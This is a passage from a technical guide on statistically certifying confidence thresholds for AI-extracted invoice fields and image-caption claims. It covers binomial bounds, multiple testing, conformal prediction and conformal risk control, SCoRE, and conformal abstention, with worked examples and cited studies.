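A few errors do not rule out a threshold, but they raise the number of accepted fields it needs:

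| Errors among accepted fields | Fields needed, one threshold | Fields needed, 20 thresholds with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 597 |
| 1 | 473 | 818 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,009 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,185 |

The minimum of 299 fields is too few to plan for, because a threshold with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of producing no errors in a sample that small. For that threshold to have an 80% chance of passing, the company needs a sample of nearly 2,000 accepted fields, and the threshold passes if no more than 12 of them are wrong.

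### Trying several thresholds

The last column of the table applies when the company tries 20 thresholds, each of which might pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20 and tests each threshold at 0.25%, which keeps the chance of passing any unsafe threshold at or below 5%. The correction works even though neighbouring thresholds share most of their fields. Xu and colleagues also tried the upper bound without a correction. The bound should have let at most 10% of the splits exceed the target, but between 11% and 21% did.

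The required sample grows slowly with the number of tests. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, accounts for 315 tests and needs 171 accepted examples with no errors to certify a 5% error target. That is about three times the 59 required for one test.

#### Selection with guaranteed risk

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to reduce the number of tests. Their method, selection with guaranteed risk, sorts the calibration examples by score and tests the threshold in the middle. If the upper bound is below the target, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. With 2,000 examples the search takes 11 tests, so each gets an eleventh of the 5%.

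One test of the method used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with about 5,000 images for calibration. With a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% certainty, the threshold accepted the predictions for 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of those predictions were wrong. On CIFAR-100, which is harder and has 100 classes, the threshold for a 2% target accepted only 21.3% of predictions.

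The method's proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but the search picks each one after seeing the labels at the previous one. This is harmless if selective risk falls steadily as the threshold rises, which is not guaranteed. The printed algorithm also returns the last threshold it tried, even if that one failed, so software should instead return the loosest one that passed.

#### Learn then Test

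*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that its selective risk exceeds the target. The *p*-value is the binomial probability of *k* or fewer errors if the risk were exactly at the target, and it is at most δ exactly when *U* is at most the target. Any procedure that limits the chance of even one false rejection then gives a set of certified thresholds. The company can pick the one with the highest coverage without further correction.

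Bonferroni is one such procedure. Fixed-sequence testing usually does better when the company can guess which thresholds are safest. It tests them in an order fixed beforehand, normally from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) explains why this needs no correction. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it passes the first unsafe one in the sequence, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds even if risk does not fall steadily, though a poor order may stop the tests too early.

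The first threshold tested should accept several hundred calibration fields. The strictest threshold may accept only 50, which is too few to pass a 1% target even with no errors, and the sequence would then end without certifying any threshold. The company can use the scores of unlabelled documents to find a suitable first threshold.

The stopping rule is also easy to program backwards. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restates a fixed-sequence procedure that *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used to decide when to trust a cheap model's judgement. As printed, the restated loop continues past failures and returns the first threshold that passes. Continuing after a failure removes the protection against a threshold passing by chance over repeated tries, and stopping at the first pass reduces coverage.

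The company can also avoid the correction by choosing a threshold on one labelled set and testing only that threshold on a second set, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes. The 299-field minimum then applies only to the second set, but if the threshold fails, the company needs new labels to try again.

### From labelled fields to a released threshold

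With fixed-sequence testing, the full procedure is:

1. Write down the target for selective risk and the accepted chance of failure, here 1% and 5%.
2. Freeze everything that affects a reading or its score, including the models, the prompts, the rules for canonical form and the fusion model.
3. Draw recent invoices at random and pick one field at random from each. Have people read the correct values from the page without seeing the system's readings.
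4. List the thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at any labels.
5. At the first threshold, count the accepted fields and the errors among them, and calculate the upper bound.
6. If the bound is at or below the target, go on to the next threshold. If not, stop.
7. Release the last threshold that passed. If none passed, send every field to a person.
8. Check the released threshold once on labelled documents that played no part in the earlier steps, and report its coverage together with its error rate.

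The last step follows Lonkar, who also recommends counting each document once so that invoices with many fields do not dominate the result. Picking one field per invoice has the same effect.

Suppose the company labels 2,000 fields this way. It first tries a disagreement score based on five readings of each field by different models. It then tries a fused score that ranks fields as well as the score in the first section's risk-coverage table:

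| Fields accepted | Accepted of 2,000 | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Disagreement score* | | | | | |
| All five readings match | 1,000 | 3 | 0.30% | 0.77% | Pass |
| At least four match | 1,500 | 14 | 0.93% | 1.46% | Stop |
| *Fused score* | | | | | |
| Top 50% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.47% | Pass |
| Top 60% | 1,200 | 3 | 0.25% | 0.64% | Pass |
| Top 70% | 1,400 | 6 | 0.43% | 0.84% | Pass |
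| Top 75% | 1,500 | 10 | 0.67% | 1.13% | Stop |

Each released threshold has the same guarantee, with 95% certainty, that at most 1% of accepted fields are wrong. The binomial calculation uses only the number of accepted fields and the number of errors, so it is valid for any score, even a badly calibrated one. But the disagreement score leaves 5,000 of the day's 10,000 fields for the clerk, while the fused score leaves only 3,000.

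At both stopping points the observed error rate was below 1%, so a company that looked only at that rate would have released more. The fused score's true risk reaches 1% at 80% coverage, so the uncertainty of a 2,000-field sample lowers coverage by about ten percentage points. With 10,000 labelled fields, the 75% threshold would pass with a bound of about 0.86%. A Bonferroni correction for the four fused thresholds would lower coverage by another ten points, because it would raise the bound at 70% coverage to 1.01%.

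If the company compares the two scores on the same labels and keeps the better one, it has run two sequences and again needs a correction, such as giving each sequence half of the 5%. In this example, both released thresholds would still pass.

Jin and colleagues used Learn then Test to set the threshold for every score in their bank study, so the weak scores led to very low coverage instead of more errors.

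### Tuning the score on the calibration set

The guarantee assumes that the score was fixed before anyone used the calibration labels. If a fusion model trains on the same fields that later set its threshold, it has learned some of their errors and will rank them better than it ranks new fields.

In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to extract fields from the OCR text of receipts in the CORD dataset. Gurram randomly split the receipts into calibration and test sets 40 times, with a target of 10% errors among accepted fields. When the same fields were used to train a boosted-tree score and to set its threshold, coverage reached 41.6%, but the error rate averaged 12.7% and exceeded the target in 95% of the splits. Training the score on half of the calibration receipts and setting the threshold on the other half reduced coverage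 to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%.

A simple regression on five signals was much less able to memorise the fields, and its error rate was only 10.5% when it was fitted on the same fields used to set the threshold. A team that starts with a simple score may therefore see no harm in reusing labels, then get more errors when it switches to a more flexible model.

A threshold also stops being valid if the scoring method changes. Xu and colleagues set a threshold using scores from whole images, then let the model zoom in on parts of an image and used the highest score. Zooming raised the scores of false claims as well as true ones, and the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 splits. They restored the guarantee by setting the threshold using scores obtained after zooming.

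### Counting fields from one document as independent

Labelling a whole invoice takes little longer than finding the invoice and labelling one field, so companies are likely to label all of them. But a poor scan or an unfamiliar layout can cause several errors on the same page, and 20 fields from one invoice then hold less information than 20 fields from different invoices. If each document contributes *m* accepted fields and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the design effect is

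1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of fields divided by the design effect. With 20 fields per invoice, even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1.95, so 2,000 fields are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones.

Gurram found design effects between 1.84 and 2.45 on three sets of receipts and forms. The same regression score released very different shares of the receipt fields, depending on how strictly Gurram treated this dependence:

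| How the threshold was set, 10% target | Coverage | Average error rate | Splits over target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate controlled only on average | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| Binomial bound, fields treated as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| Binomial bound, sample size reduced by the design effect | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Bound that treats documents as independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first row gives a weaker guarantee, close to that of conformal risk control. The error rate stays at or below the target on average over many calibration sets, but may exceed it for any one of them. The other three rows aim for 90% certainty. The second row relies on an assumption that the receipts violate, and it stayed within its limits only because the procedure was somewhat conservative.

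Only the method in the last row relies on an assumption that fits the data, and it limits the average error rate per document instead of the rate over all fields. The method certified nothing in almost half of the splits. When Gurram also trained the score on separate receipts, coverage fell to 0.6%, because only half of the calibration receipts were left to set the threshold.

For a company with plenty of invoices, the simplest solution is to use one field from each. If it has few invoices and labels every field, using the reduced sample size is a reasonable compromise, although *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) leaves open how many documents this correction needs to be accurate.

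Examples can be dependent even when they don't share a page. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) pooled answers from five models to the same mathematics problems. Errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45, so five answers to it provided less information than two independent answers would have. A company that pools readings from several models to enlarge its calibration set would likewise have fewer independent examples than readings.

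### Labels that are wrong

Random labelling mistakes usually make the threshold too strict. Most fields are read correctly, so a random mistake is more likely to mark a correct reading as wrong than a wrong one as correct. *IntroConformal* (2026) flipped up to 15% of the labels on claims about images. The error rate stayed below the target, but the share of claims withheld rose from 25% to 77%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that flipping 10% of the labels cut the share of exam questions answered from 84.9% to 8.5%.

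If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, a group of perfect readings will appear to have 1% errors, and no realistic sample can certify that the group meets a 1% target. The company should have a second person check every apparent error among the accepted fields. That person should also check a random sample of the apparent successes, so that the company doesn't correct only the labelling mistakes that count against the system.

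Labelling mistakes that mark wrong values as correct are more dangerous. A clerk who sees the system's reading while labelling may approve a plausible wrong value, and a second model used for labelling may repeat the first model's error. If the labels miss 30% of the wrong values, a certified limit of 1% allows a true error rate of about 1.4%, and the calibration results would not show the difference.

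In Gurram's study, the automatic labels erred on the safe side by overstating the error rate. Three people re-examined 149 accepted fields and found two wrong, or 1.3%, compared with the labels' estimate of nearly 10%. They judged 21% of the apparent errors on these receipts to be correct readings, and found no wrong value that the labels had marked as right. Removing 21% of the errors would lower a 10% error rate only to about 8%, so if the sample was representative, the mislabelled fields were probably concentrated among those that the score accepted.

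### When no threshold meets the target

Some scores cannot meet a strict target at any threshold. Lee and colleagues tested several ways of selecting among 2,326 answers, of which 4.3% were wrong, an error rate close to that in the invoice example. Their own method solved each problem several more times and released an answer if enough of the new solutions agreed with it. It met a 1.5% error target on all 15 splits of the data and released 76% of the answers on average. It met a 0.5% target on only five splits, and no other method met that target on any split. Two scores based on the model's own confidence ranked answers better than chance but met no target from 0.5% to 2% on any split.

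The same study shows why a company should accept that outcome. Without a correction for testing 23 rules, the test approved a rule on every split at the 0.5% target, but some of these rules exceeded the target on new answers. With the correction, the test approved a rule on a third of the splits, and none exceeded the target.

Tied scores are a common cause of failure, because a threshold must accept or decline all fields with the same score. In one of Gurram's runs, a failed processing step filled one of the signals with zeros, which cut the number of distinct scores from 1,702 to 257. The smallest group that any threshold could accept then contained 245 fields and had an error rate of 11.4%, above the 10% target. Certified coverage fell from 3.0% to 0.1%.

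The results at the strictest threshold suggest what to do next. If 200 fields passed without an error, the score may be good enough, and the company should label more fields. If 1,000 fields passed and 26 were wrong, as could happen with two models that share half their errors, more labels will not help. The company needs a better score, a looser target or a person to check every field.

A looser target doesn't always require new labels. *ShiftGuard* notes that if the upper bounds hold for all thresholds at once, as they do with a Bonferroni correction, the company can compare the same bounds with a second target at no extra risk. Whether the looser target is worth using depends on what errors and checks cost. In the running example, the break-even error rate is 2%.

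## What conformal guarantees cover and what they leave out

In the invoice example, a 95%-certain limit on the error rate among accepted fields reduced coverage by about ten percentage points. Conformal methods usually reduce coverage less, because they control errors only on average. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing these methods in the late 1990s. The guarantees hold for any model, however inaccurate, but most of the methods limit something other than the error rate among accepted answers.

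### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a company wants a model to identify which of its 300 suppliers sent an invoice, and the model gives each supplier a probability. Split conformal prediction returns a set of suppliers instead of a single one. It makes the sets just large enough to contain the right supplier for a chosen share of invoices, say 90%:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a value fits the model's output badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the value.
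2. Compute the score of the correct supplier for each of *n* labelled calibration invoices.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted share of misses, here 10%.
4. For a new invoice, put every supplier whose score is no higher than that one into the set.

With 999 calibration invoices, *k* is 900. If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every supplier with a probability of at least 0.15. The set will usually contain one name for a clear letterhead and perhaps two or three for a smudged one. If no supplier reaches 0.15, the set is empty and the system should decline.

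The guarantee depends only on ranks. If the new invoice is exchangeable with the calibration invoices, the score of its correct supplier is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the *k*th smallest calibration score is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1), or slightly more if there are ties. With 20 calibration invoices and a 90% target, the *n* + 1 in step 3 puts the cut-off at the 19th smallest score, which gives coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. The 18th would give only 18/21, or 86%. If *k* is larger than *n*, the set must include every supplier, so a 99% target needs at least 99 calibration invoices to exclude any.

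The 90% guarantee holds even for a poor model, which reaches that set coverage with larger sets. But new invoices must resemble the calibration invoices, so set coverage can be much lower after a change of scanner. It can also be much lower for one supplier, because the 90% is an average over all kinds of invoice. The 90% is also an average over calibration samples. With 999 calibration invoices, the true set coverage for any one sample will usually be between 88% and 92%.

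Most extraction fields have no list of candidates to choose from. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that a correct free-text answer can also take many equivalent forms, which makes a nonconformity score hard to define. One workaround is to build the set from repeated samples of the model's answers. Coverage then can't exceed the share of inputs whose samples include the right answer, so the method fails when the model makes a systematic error.

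### When a set contains only one value

A natural release rule is to accept a value when it is the only one in its set, and to send larger sets to a clerk. Set coverage does not limit the error rate of this rule. Suppose 1,000 documents give these results:

| Size of set | Documents | Right value missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 600 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Several values | 400 | 20 | 5.0% |
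| All sets | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

The prediction sets include the right value exactly 90% of the time, as intended, but 13.3% of the values released without review are wrong. Misses can concentrate in the one-value sets because a larger set has more chances to include the right value, while a confident misreading produces a set containing only the wrong value.

The guarantee does give a weaker limit on errors among one-value sets. If at most 10% of all sets miss the right value and 60% of sets have one value, at most 10% ÷ 60%, or 16.7%, of the one-value sets can be wrong. To lower that limit to 1%, the company would need a set coverage of 99.4%, assuming the 60% share stayed the same. But a higher coverage target makes the sets larger, so fewer would have only one value, and the company would have to measure that share again.

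### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missed values to other kinds of loss, provided that the loss never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it increases, *R*(λ) the average loss on the *n* calibration examples, and *B* the largest possible loss. The method picks the smallest λ for which

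[*n*/(*n* + 1)] × *R*(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new example is then at most α. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the right value and 0 otherwise.

To decide which fields to release, the company can let λ be the confidence threshold and count a loss of 1 for every wrong value that the system releases. The condition becomes

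(released errors + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the new field being an error. Suppose we already knew the new field's outcome and chose the loosest threshold with an average loss of at most α over all *n* + 1 fields. Because the fields are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is also at most α. The real threshold is set as if the new field were an error, so it is at least as strict as the hypothetical one, and a stricter threshold can't release more errors.

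With 2,000 calibration fields and a 1% limit, the threshold can let through up to 19 errors. On the invoice example's risk-coverage curve, this corresponds to accepting about 82% of fields.

The limit holds on average across calibration samples, but the error rate for any single sample can be above or below it. In one of the paper's tests, software marked polyp pixels in images of the gut, with the aim of missing at most 10% of them. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

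When applied to released values, the method limits only marginal risk, which leaves the error rate among accepted answers open. Suppose the company sets a 5% limit and the system accepts 400 of 1,000 documents. The limit allows 50 errors, and if all 50 occur, 12.5% of the accepted documents are wrong. In general,

selective risk = marginal risk ÷ coverage.

A poor confidence score makes this problem worse, because the system uses up its allowance of errors after accepting fewer documents.

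### Adapting the formula to accepted answers

Selective risk can be written as a loss too. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, uses these values:

| | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Reading is right | 0 | α |
| Reading is wrong | 1 | α |

The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among accepted readings is at most α. But raising the threshold past a correct reading increases its loss from 0 to α, so a stricter threshold doesn't always lower the loss, and the proof no longer holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that the formula can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise with λ.

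They also offered a repair, which replaces each example's loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. This doesn't work for selective risk, because even a correct reading would have a loss of α at every threshold, since the system always declines it at a strict enough threshold. The average loss could then never fall below α, the correction term would push it above α, and the system would decline every field.

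*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a second fix, which applies the same operation to the average loss instead of to each example's loss. In the invoice case, it would choose the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate meets the target, provided all stricter thresholds meet it too. This version makes no allowance for sampling error, and its guarantee holds only in the limit, as the calibration set grows toward infinity.

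Angelopoulos's 2026 paper instead measures how much the result depends on any single calibration example. If removing one example barely moves the threshold, the expected loss can exceed α by only a small amount, β. The software estimates β by resampling the calibration data, then lowers the target to compensate.

One test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 images for calibration and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted predictions. The estimate of β was 0.006. Accuracy was just under 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee, accepted noticeably fewer predictions.

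A β of 0.006 is small compared with a 10% error target but is more than half of a 1% target. β also measures excess loss, which has to be divided by coverage to give the excess error rate. At 40% coverage, a β of 0.006 would allow another 1.5 percentage points of errors. The paper's printed bound on accuracy leaves out this division. There is also no proof yet that the resampled estimate of β is large enough.

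### SCoRE and its forerunners

A company that processes invoices in batches can get a guarantee that applies directly to the accepted ones. Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès introduced the basic method, conformal selection, in 2023 for tasks such as choosing drug candidates for laboratory tests. The method limits the expected share of failures among the chosen candidates. In 2024, Gui, Jin and Ren used the same idea in conformal alignment, which selects AI outputs, such as radiology reports, that are likely to match an expert's work.

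Both methods treat each output as either acceptable or not. SCoRE (Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values), the method that Bai and Jin proposed in March 2026, also handles graded losses, such as the number of mistakes in a report. It can limit either of two quantities:

- **Marginal deployment risk** is the expected loss from an output, counted as zero if the system declines it.
- **Selective deployment risk** is the total loss from the released outputs in a batch divided by the number released, averaged over many batches. A batch with no releases counts as zero.

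SCoRE gives each new output an e-value, a number that is never negative and is large when the evidence suggests a low loss. If *L* is the output's unknown loss, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the e-value *E* must satisfy

average of (*L* × *E*) ≤ 1.

The system limits marginal deployment risk to α by releasing an output when *E* is at least 1/α. For every released output, α × *E* is at least 1, so the loss *L* is no more than α × *L* × *E*, which averages at most α. In practice, this rule makes exactly the same decisions as conformal risk control.

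The limit on selective deployment risk requires a batch. For fields that are simply right or wrong, the procedure is:

1. For each possible cut-off, estimate the marginal risk from the calibration set as (accepted errors + 1)/(*n* + 1).
2. Divide this by the share of the new batch that the cut-off would accept, to estimate selective risk.
3. Find the loosest cut-off whose estimate is at most α.
4. Give each new field that passes this cut-off an e-value of (*n* + 1)/(accepted errors + 1), and give all others zero.
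5. Release the largest group of *k* fields whose e-values are all at least *m*/(α*k*), where *m* is the size of the batch.

Suppose the company has 2,000 calibration fields, a batch of 1,000 new ones and a 1% target. The loosest cut-off that meets the target accepts 780 new fields and 13 calibration fields that contain errors. The estimated marginal risk is 14/2,001, or 0.70%, and dividing by 78% coverage gives an estimated selective risk of 0.90%. Each of the 780 fields gets an e-value of 2,001/14, or 143. The minimum e-value for releasing a group of 780 is 1,000/(0.01 × 780), or 128, so the system releases them all.

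With the same number of labels and equally good scores, fixed-sequence testing released 70% of fields. Part of the extra coverage comes from the weaker guarantee, which holds on average instead of with 95% certainty.

For right-or-wrong fields, these steps give the same result as conformal selection. With graded losses, the new output's loss is unknown, so the software calculates the e-value for every possible loss and keeps the lowest, which makes SCoRE somewhat conservative. Bai and Jin offer a variant that divides all e-values in a batch by one random number between 0 and 1. This variant keeps the guarantee and never releases fewer outputs than the original, but two runs on the same batch can release different outputs.

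#### Small batches and empty batches

The selective guarantee depends on batch size. In a batch of one, the selective deployment risk is the same as the marginal risk, because a released output counts at its full loss and a withheld output counts as zero. This method therefore guarantees nothing about accepted answers when a program processes each invoice as it arrives. To get that guarantee, the program would have to collect invoices and decide on them together, for example at the end of the day.

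Counting empty batches as zero can also hide a high error rate. If nine batches in ten have no released outputs and 10% of the outputs released from the remaining batch are wrong, the selective deployment risk is 1%, but the error rate among released outputs is 10%. The company should also track the error rate in batches with released outputs. With large batches and a useful score, empty batches are rare and the two measures are nearly equal.

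#### The radiology test

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on chest X-ray reports written by a vision-language model. They drew 600 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with radiologists' reports. They used 100 to tune the uncertainty measures and randomly split the other 500 into 200 for training a model that predicts the loss, 100 for calibration and 200 for testing. They repeated the random split 100 times.

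A program called CheXbert labelled each of 14 possible findings as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned, in both the generated report and the radiologist's. The loss was

number of mismatches on findings that the radiologist's report marks as present + ½ × number of other mismatches,

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. To predict this loss, a random forest used 12 measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy and how much several reports on the same image resembled one another.

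The measured risks were close to the targets for both kinds of limit, even with only 100 calibration cases. The randomised variants came slightly closer to the selective targets than the standard version and released slightly more useful content. But 100 cases are too few for a strict target, because the allowance for the new report alone is 1/101, or about 1%, of the maximum loss.

A limit on average loss also doesn't control how mistakes are spread across reports. Six reports with one mistake each have the same average as five perfect reports and one with six mistakes. If a single badly wrong report could harm a patient, the loss should rise faster than the number of mistakes, or any serious mistake should receive the maximum loss. CheXbert's labelling errors also affect the loss, so the guarantee covers agreement between two sets of automatic labels, which may differ from agreement between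 the reports themselves.

In simulations with 1,000 calibration examples, SCoRE released far more outputs than baselines that met the same targets with high probability. Those baselines relied on Hoeffding's inequality or similar general bounds, which are much looser than the exact binomial bound when errors are rare. SCoRE's advantage over a well-chosen high-probability method on invoice fields would therefore be smaller than in the simulations.

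### Conformal abstention for language models

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applied conformal risk control to language models that answer questions in free text. The system samples several answers to a question, has the model judge how similar they are, and uses this agreement as a confidence score *g*. As *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes it, the system uses conformal risk control to choose a threshold λ, then answers if *g* is at least λ and abstains otherwise.

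The method kept the error rate within its limit on Temporal Sequences, a dataset with long answers, and abstained much less often than systems that used log-probability. But the two approaches performed about equally well on TriviaQA, which has short answers. Most extraction fields are closer to the short answers, so these results give little reason to expect the method to have an advantage in extraction.

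The limit applies to the wrong answers the model gives, as a share of all questions, so it is another limit on marginal risk. It also depends on how the software judges correctness. The 2024 method counts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference exceeds a second threshold, which a separate conformal procedure sets. For an invoice total, requiring an exact match after canonicalisation would avoid this extra source of error.

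Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that operators need a guarantee about the answers a model gives, since they can already see how often it abstains. Their method first fixes the share of questions to answer. It then sets the threshold at the matching quantile of the uncertainty scores from *n* calibration questions, with the usual *n* + 1 correction. If no scores tie, the chance of answering a new question is between the chosen share and that share plus 1/(*n* + 1).

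This first step needs only scores, not correct answers, so a company could run it on unlabelled invoices to control how many fields reach the clerks. If the clerks can check 20% of the daily volume, the company can set coverage at 80%, and their workload will average close to 20%.

The second step estimates accuracy with Bayes' rule:

accuracy among answers given = (share of correct answers kept × overall accuracy) ÷ share of questions answered.

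Xu and colleagues present this as a guaranteed minimum, after small corrections to the first and last terms. But the formula treats the accuracy observed on the calibration set as the true accuracy. The result is nearly the same as the observed accuracy among accepted answers, with no real allowance for sampling error.

In the invoice example, the fused score had an observed error rate of 0.67% at 75% coverage, but that threshold failed the 1% target because the binomial bound was 1.13%. With 1,900 of the 2,000 calibration readings correct overall, the formula gives a minimum accuracy of 99.26%, or at most 0.74% errors, so the same threshold would pass. On a set of simple factual questions, measured accuracy stayed above the formula's minimum at all the thresholds that Xu and colleagues tried, but a good result on one dataset doesn't make that estimated minimum a guarantee.

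The paper also contributes a better confidence score. As the model writes each token, the software tracks the model's internal representation from layer to layer. It measures how strongly the parts of the network thought to store facts change that representation, how far they rotate it, and whether it points in a direction typical of correct answers. A boosted-tree classifier turns these measurements into a confidence for each token. The method needs access to the model's internal state, so it can't be used with most commercial services.

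With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the new score had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.86 on six question datasets, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for token probability. The comparison favours the new score, because 80% of each dataset was used to build and train it, while token probability needs no labels. Accuracy among the released answers averaged 75.0% across the six datasets, the highest of the methods tested. A quarter of released answers were still wrong on average, so even a guarantee about the right quantity is of little use for payments if the model and score are this weak. All six datasets were text only.

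### Comparing the guarantees

The methods differ in what they limit and in how often the limit holds:

| Method | What it limits | How the limit holds | Applies to | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Chance that the set misses the right value | On average | One new case | Exchangeable data |
| Conformal risk control, conformal abstention (2024), SCoRE for marginal risk | Loss from released outputs, counted over all inputs | On average | One new case | Exchangeable data; for conformal risk control, a loss that never rises with caution |
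| Conformal risk control with stability correction | Error rate among accepted answers | On average | One new case | Exchangeable data and a large enough estimate of β |
| Conformal selection, conformal alignment, SCoRE for selective risk | Loss per released output | On average | A batch | Calibration data and batch exchangeable together |
| Xu and colleagues, first step | Share of inputs answered | On average | One new case | Exchangeable data without tied scores |
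| Learn then Test with a binomial bound | Error rate among accepted answers | With chosen certainty, such as 95% | All later cases at that threshold | Independent cases from the same source |

A guarantee that holds on average is averaged over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that misses the target. Suppose 100 companies each label their own sample and set a threshold for a 1% error rate. Under an average guarantee, their mean error rate will be at most 1%, but perhaps 40 of them will exceed it, most by a little and a few by more. If the guarantee instead holds with 95% confidence, about 95 or more of the companies will meet the target.

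How much this matters depends on how often a company recalibrates. If it draws a fresh labelled sample every week, good and bad samples tend to cancel out over a year, and the average describes its losses well. If it sets a threshold once and uses it for a year, its losses depend on a single sample, and the extra coverage from an average guarantee may come from a threshold that is too loose. The high-probability guarantee is then worth the lost coverage, especially for fields where an error is expensive, such as bank account numbers.

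## Captions and image descriptions: accepting or withholding single claims

An invoice field holds one value, so a system can accept or decline it as a whole. A caption can make several claims, and withholding all of it because one is false also discards the true ones. Comparing two captions as whole texts does not help much either, because correct captions can mention different things. "A woman waits for a bus" and "The shop across the street is closed" may both correctly describe one photograph, yet they have no words in common and no canonical form would make them match.

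The usual solution is to split the caption into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and decide separately whether to accept or withhold each one. The number of claims that need withholding depends heavily on the model. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, checked the objects that five VLMs reported in photographs. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, 28.2% of the reported objects were not in the photographs, compared with 5.7% to 8.9% for four newer models. Much of the research on withholding claims still uses LLaVA-1.5, so the abstention rates in that research are probably higher than a current model would need.

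### From caption to claims

The procedure has five steps:

1. A VLM writes a caption.
2. A language model splits the caption into atomic claims.
3. The system scores how well the image supports each claim.
4. It keeps claims that score above a threshold and drops the rest, perhaps after rechecking those near the threshold.
5. A language model writes a new caption from the remaining claims.

*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives prompts for most of these steps. Its splitting prompt turns "He is tall, thin, and pale" into three claims, and the VLM then judges each one as true or false. The splitting prompt in *IntroConformal* also requires each claim to make sense on its own, because a claim like "She is holding it" is impossible to check without the sentence before it.

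Splitting can also create false claims. Captions often name an object without saying it is in the picture, as in "a bench for people to sit on", "a painting of a ship", "no cars are visible" or "possibly a remote control". If the splitter turns the first example into "There are people", the system will judge a claim that isn't in the caption.

Automatic detectors of false objects make the same mistake. Hsu and colleagues set each of twelve detectors to flag 10% of the objects that captions correctly reported. At that setting, the detectors flagged 14% to 80% of the objects that captions merely mentioned. Such mentions make up 4% to 5% of all object mentions in the newer models' captions and are nearly as common as real errors. Two standard measures of caption accuracy also count about half of them as errors, so a developer could improve a model's results just by making it hedge less. A splitter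 should therefore keep qualifiers such as "possibly" and "a painting of" in the claim.

### Contradiction and omission

Suppose two models describe the same street photograph. Model A outputs, "A woman in a red coat is waiting at a bus stop with a dog." Model B outputs, "A woman in a blue coat is standing on the pavement. The shop behind her is closed."

| Claim | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
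| There is a woman | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| She is wearing a coat | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Colour of the coat | Red | Blue | Contradiction |
| She is at a bus stop | Yes | Not mentioned | Omission |
| There is a dog | Yes | Not mentioned | Omission |
| The shop behind her is closed | Not mentioned | Yes | Omission |

At least one model is wrong about the colour, so the system should drop or recheck that detail. It can still report that the woman is wearing a coat. The omissions are much weaker evidence that a claim is wrong. Model B may have failed to detect the dog, or may have omitted it as a minor detail. If the system required both models to mention a claim, it would report only that a woman is wearing a coat.

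If model A's caption mentions a dog and model B's doesn't, the system can resolve the omission by asking model B whether there is a dog in the picture. The answer shows whether the models agree or contradict each other, but it is not fully independent, because the question mentions a dog. Some apparent contradictions also need a similar check. For example, if one caption mentions a bicycle and the other a motorbike, the street may contain both.

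Few studies have directly tested disagreement among captioning models, and the closest one measured how it helps readers, not how well it works as a rule for releasing claims automatically. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe nine difficult images three times. Another model split the descriptions into facts and listed the agreements, disagreements and details that only one model mentioned. Fifteen blind or low-vision people then pointed out claims that seemed unreliable.

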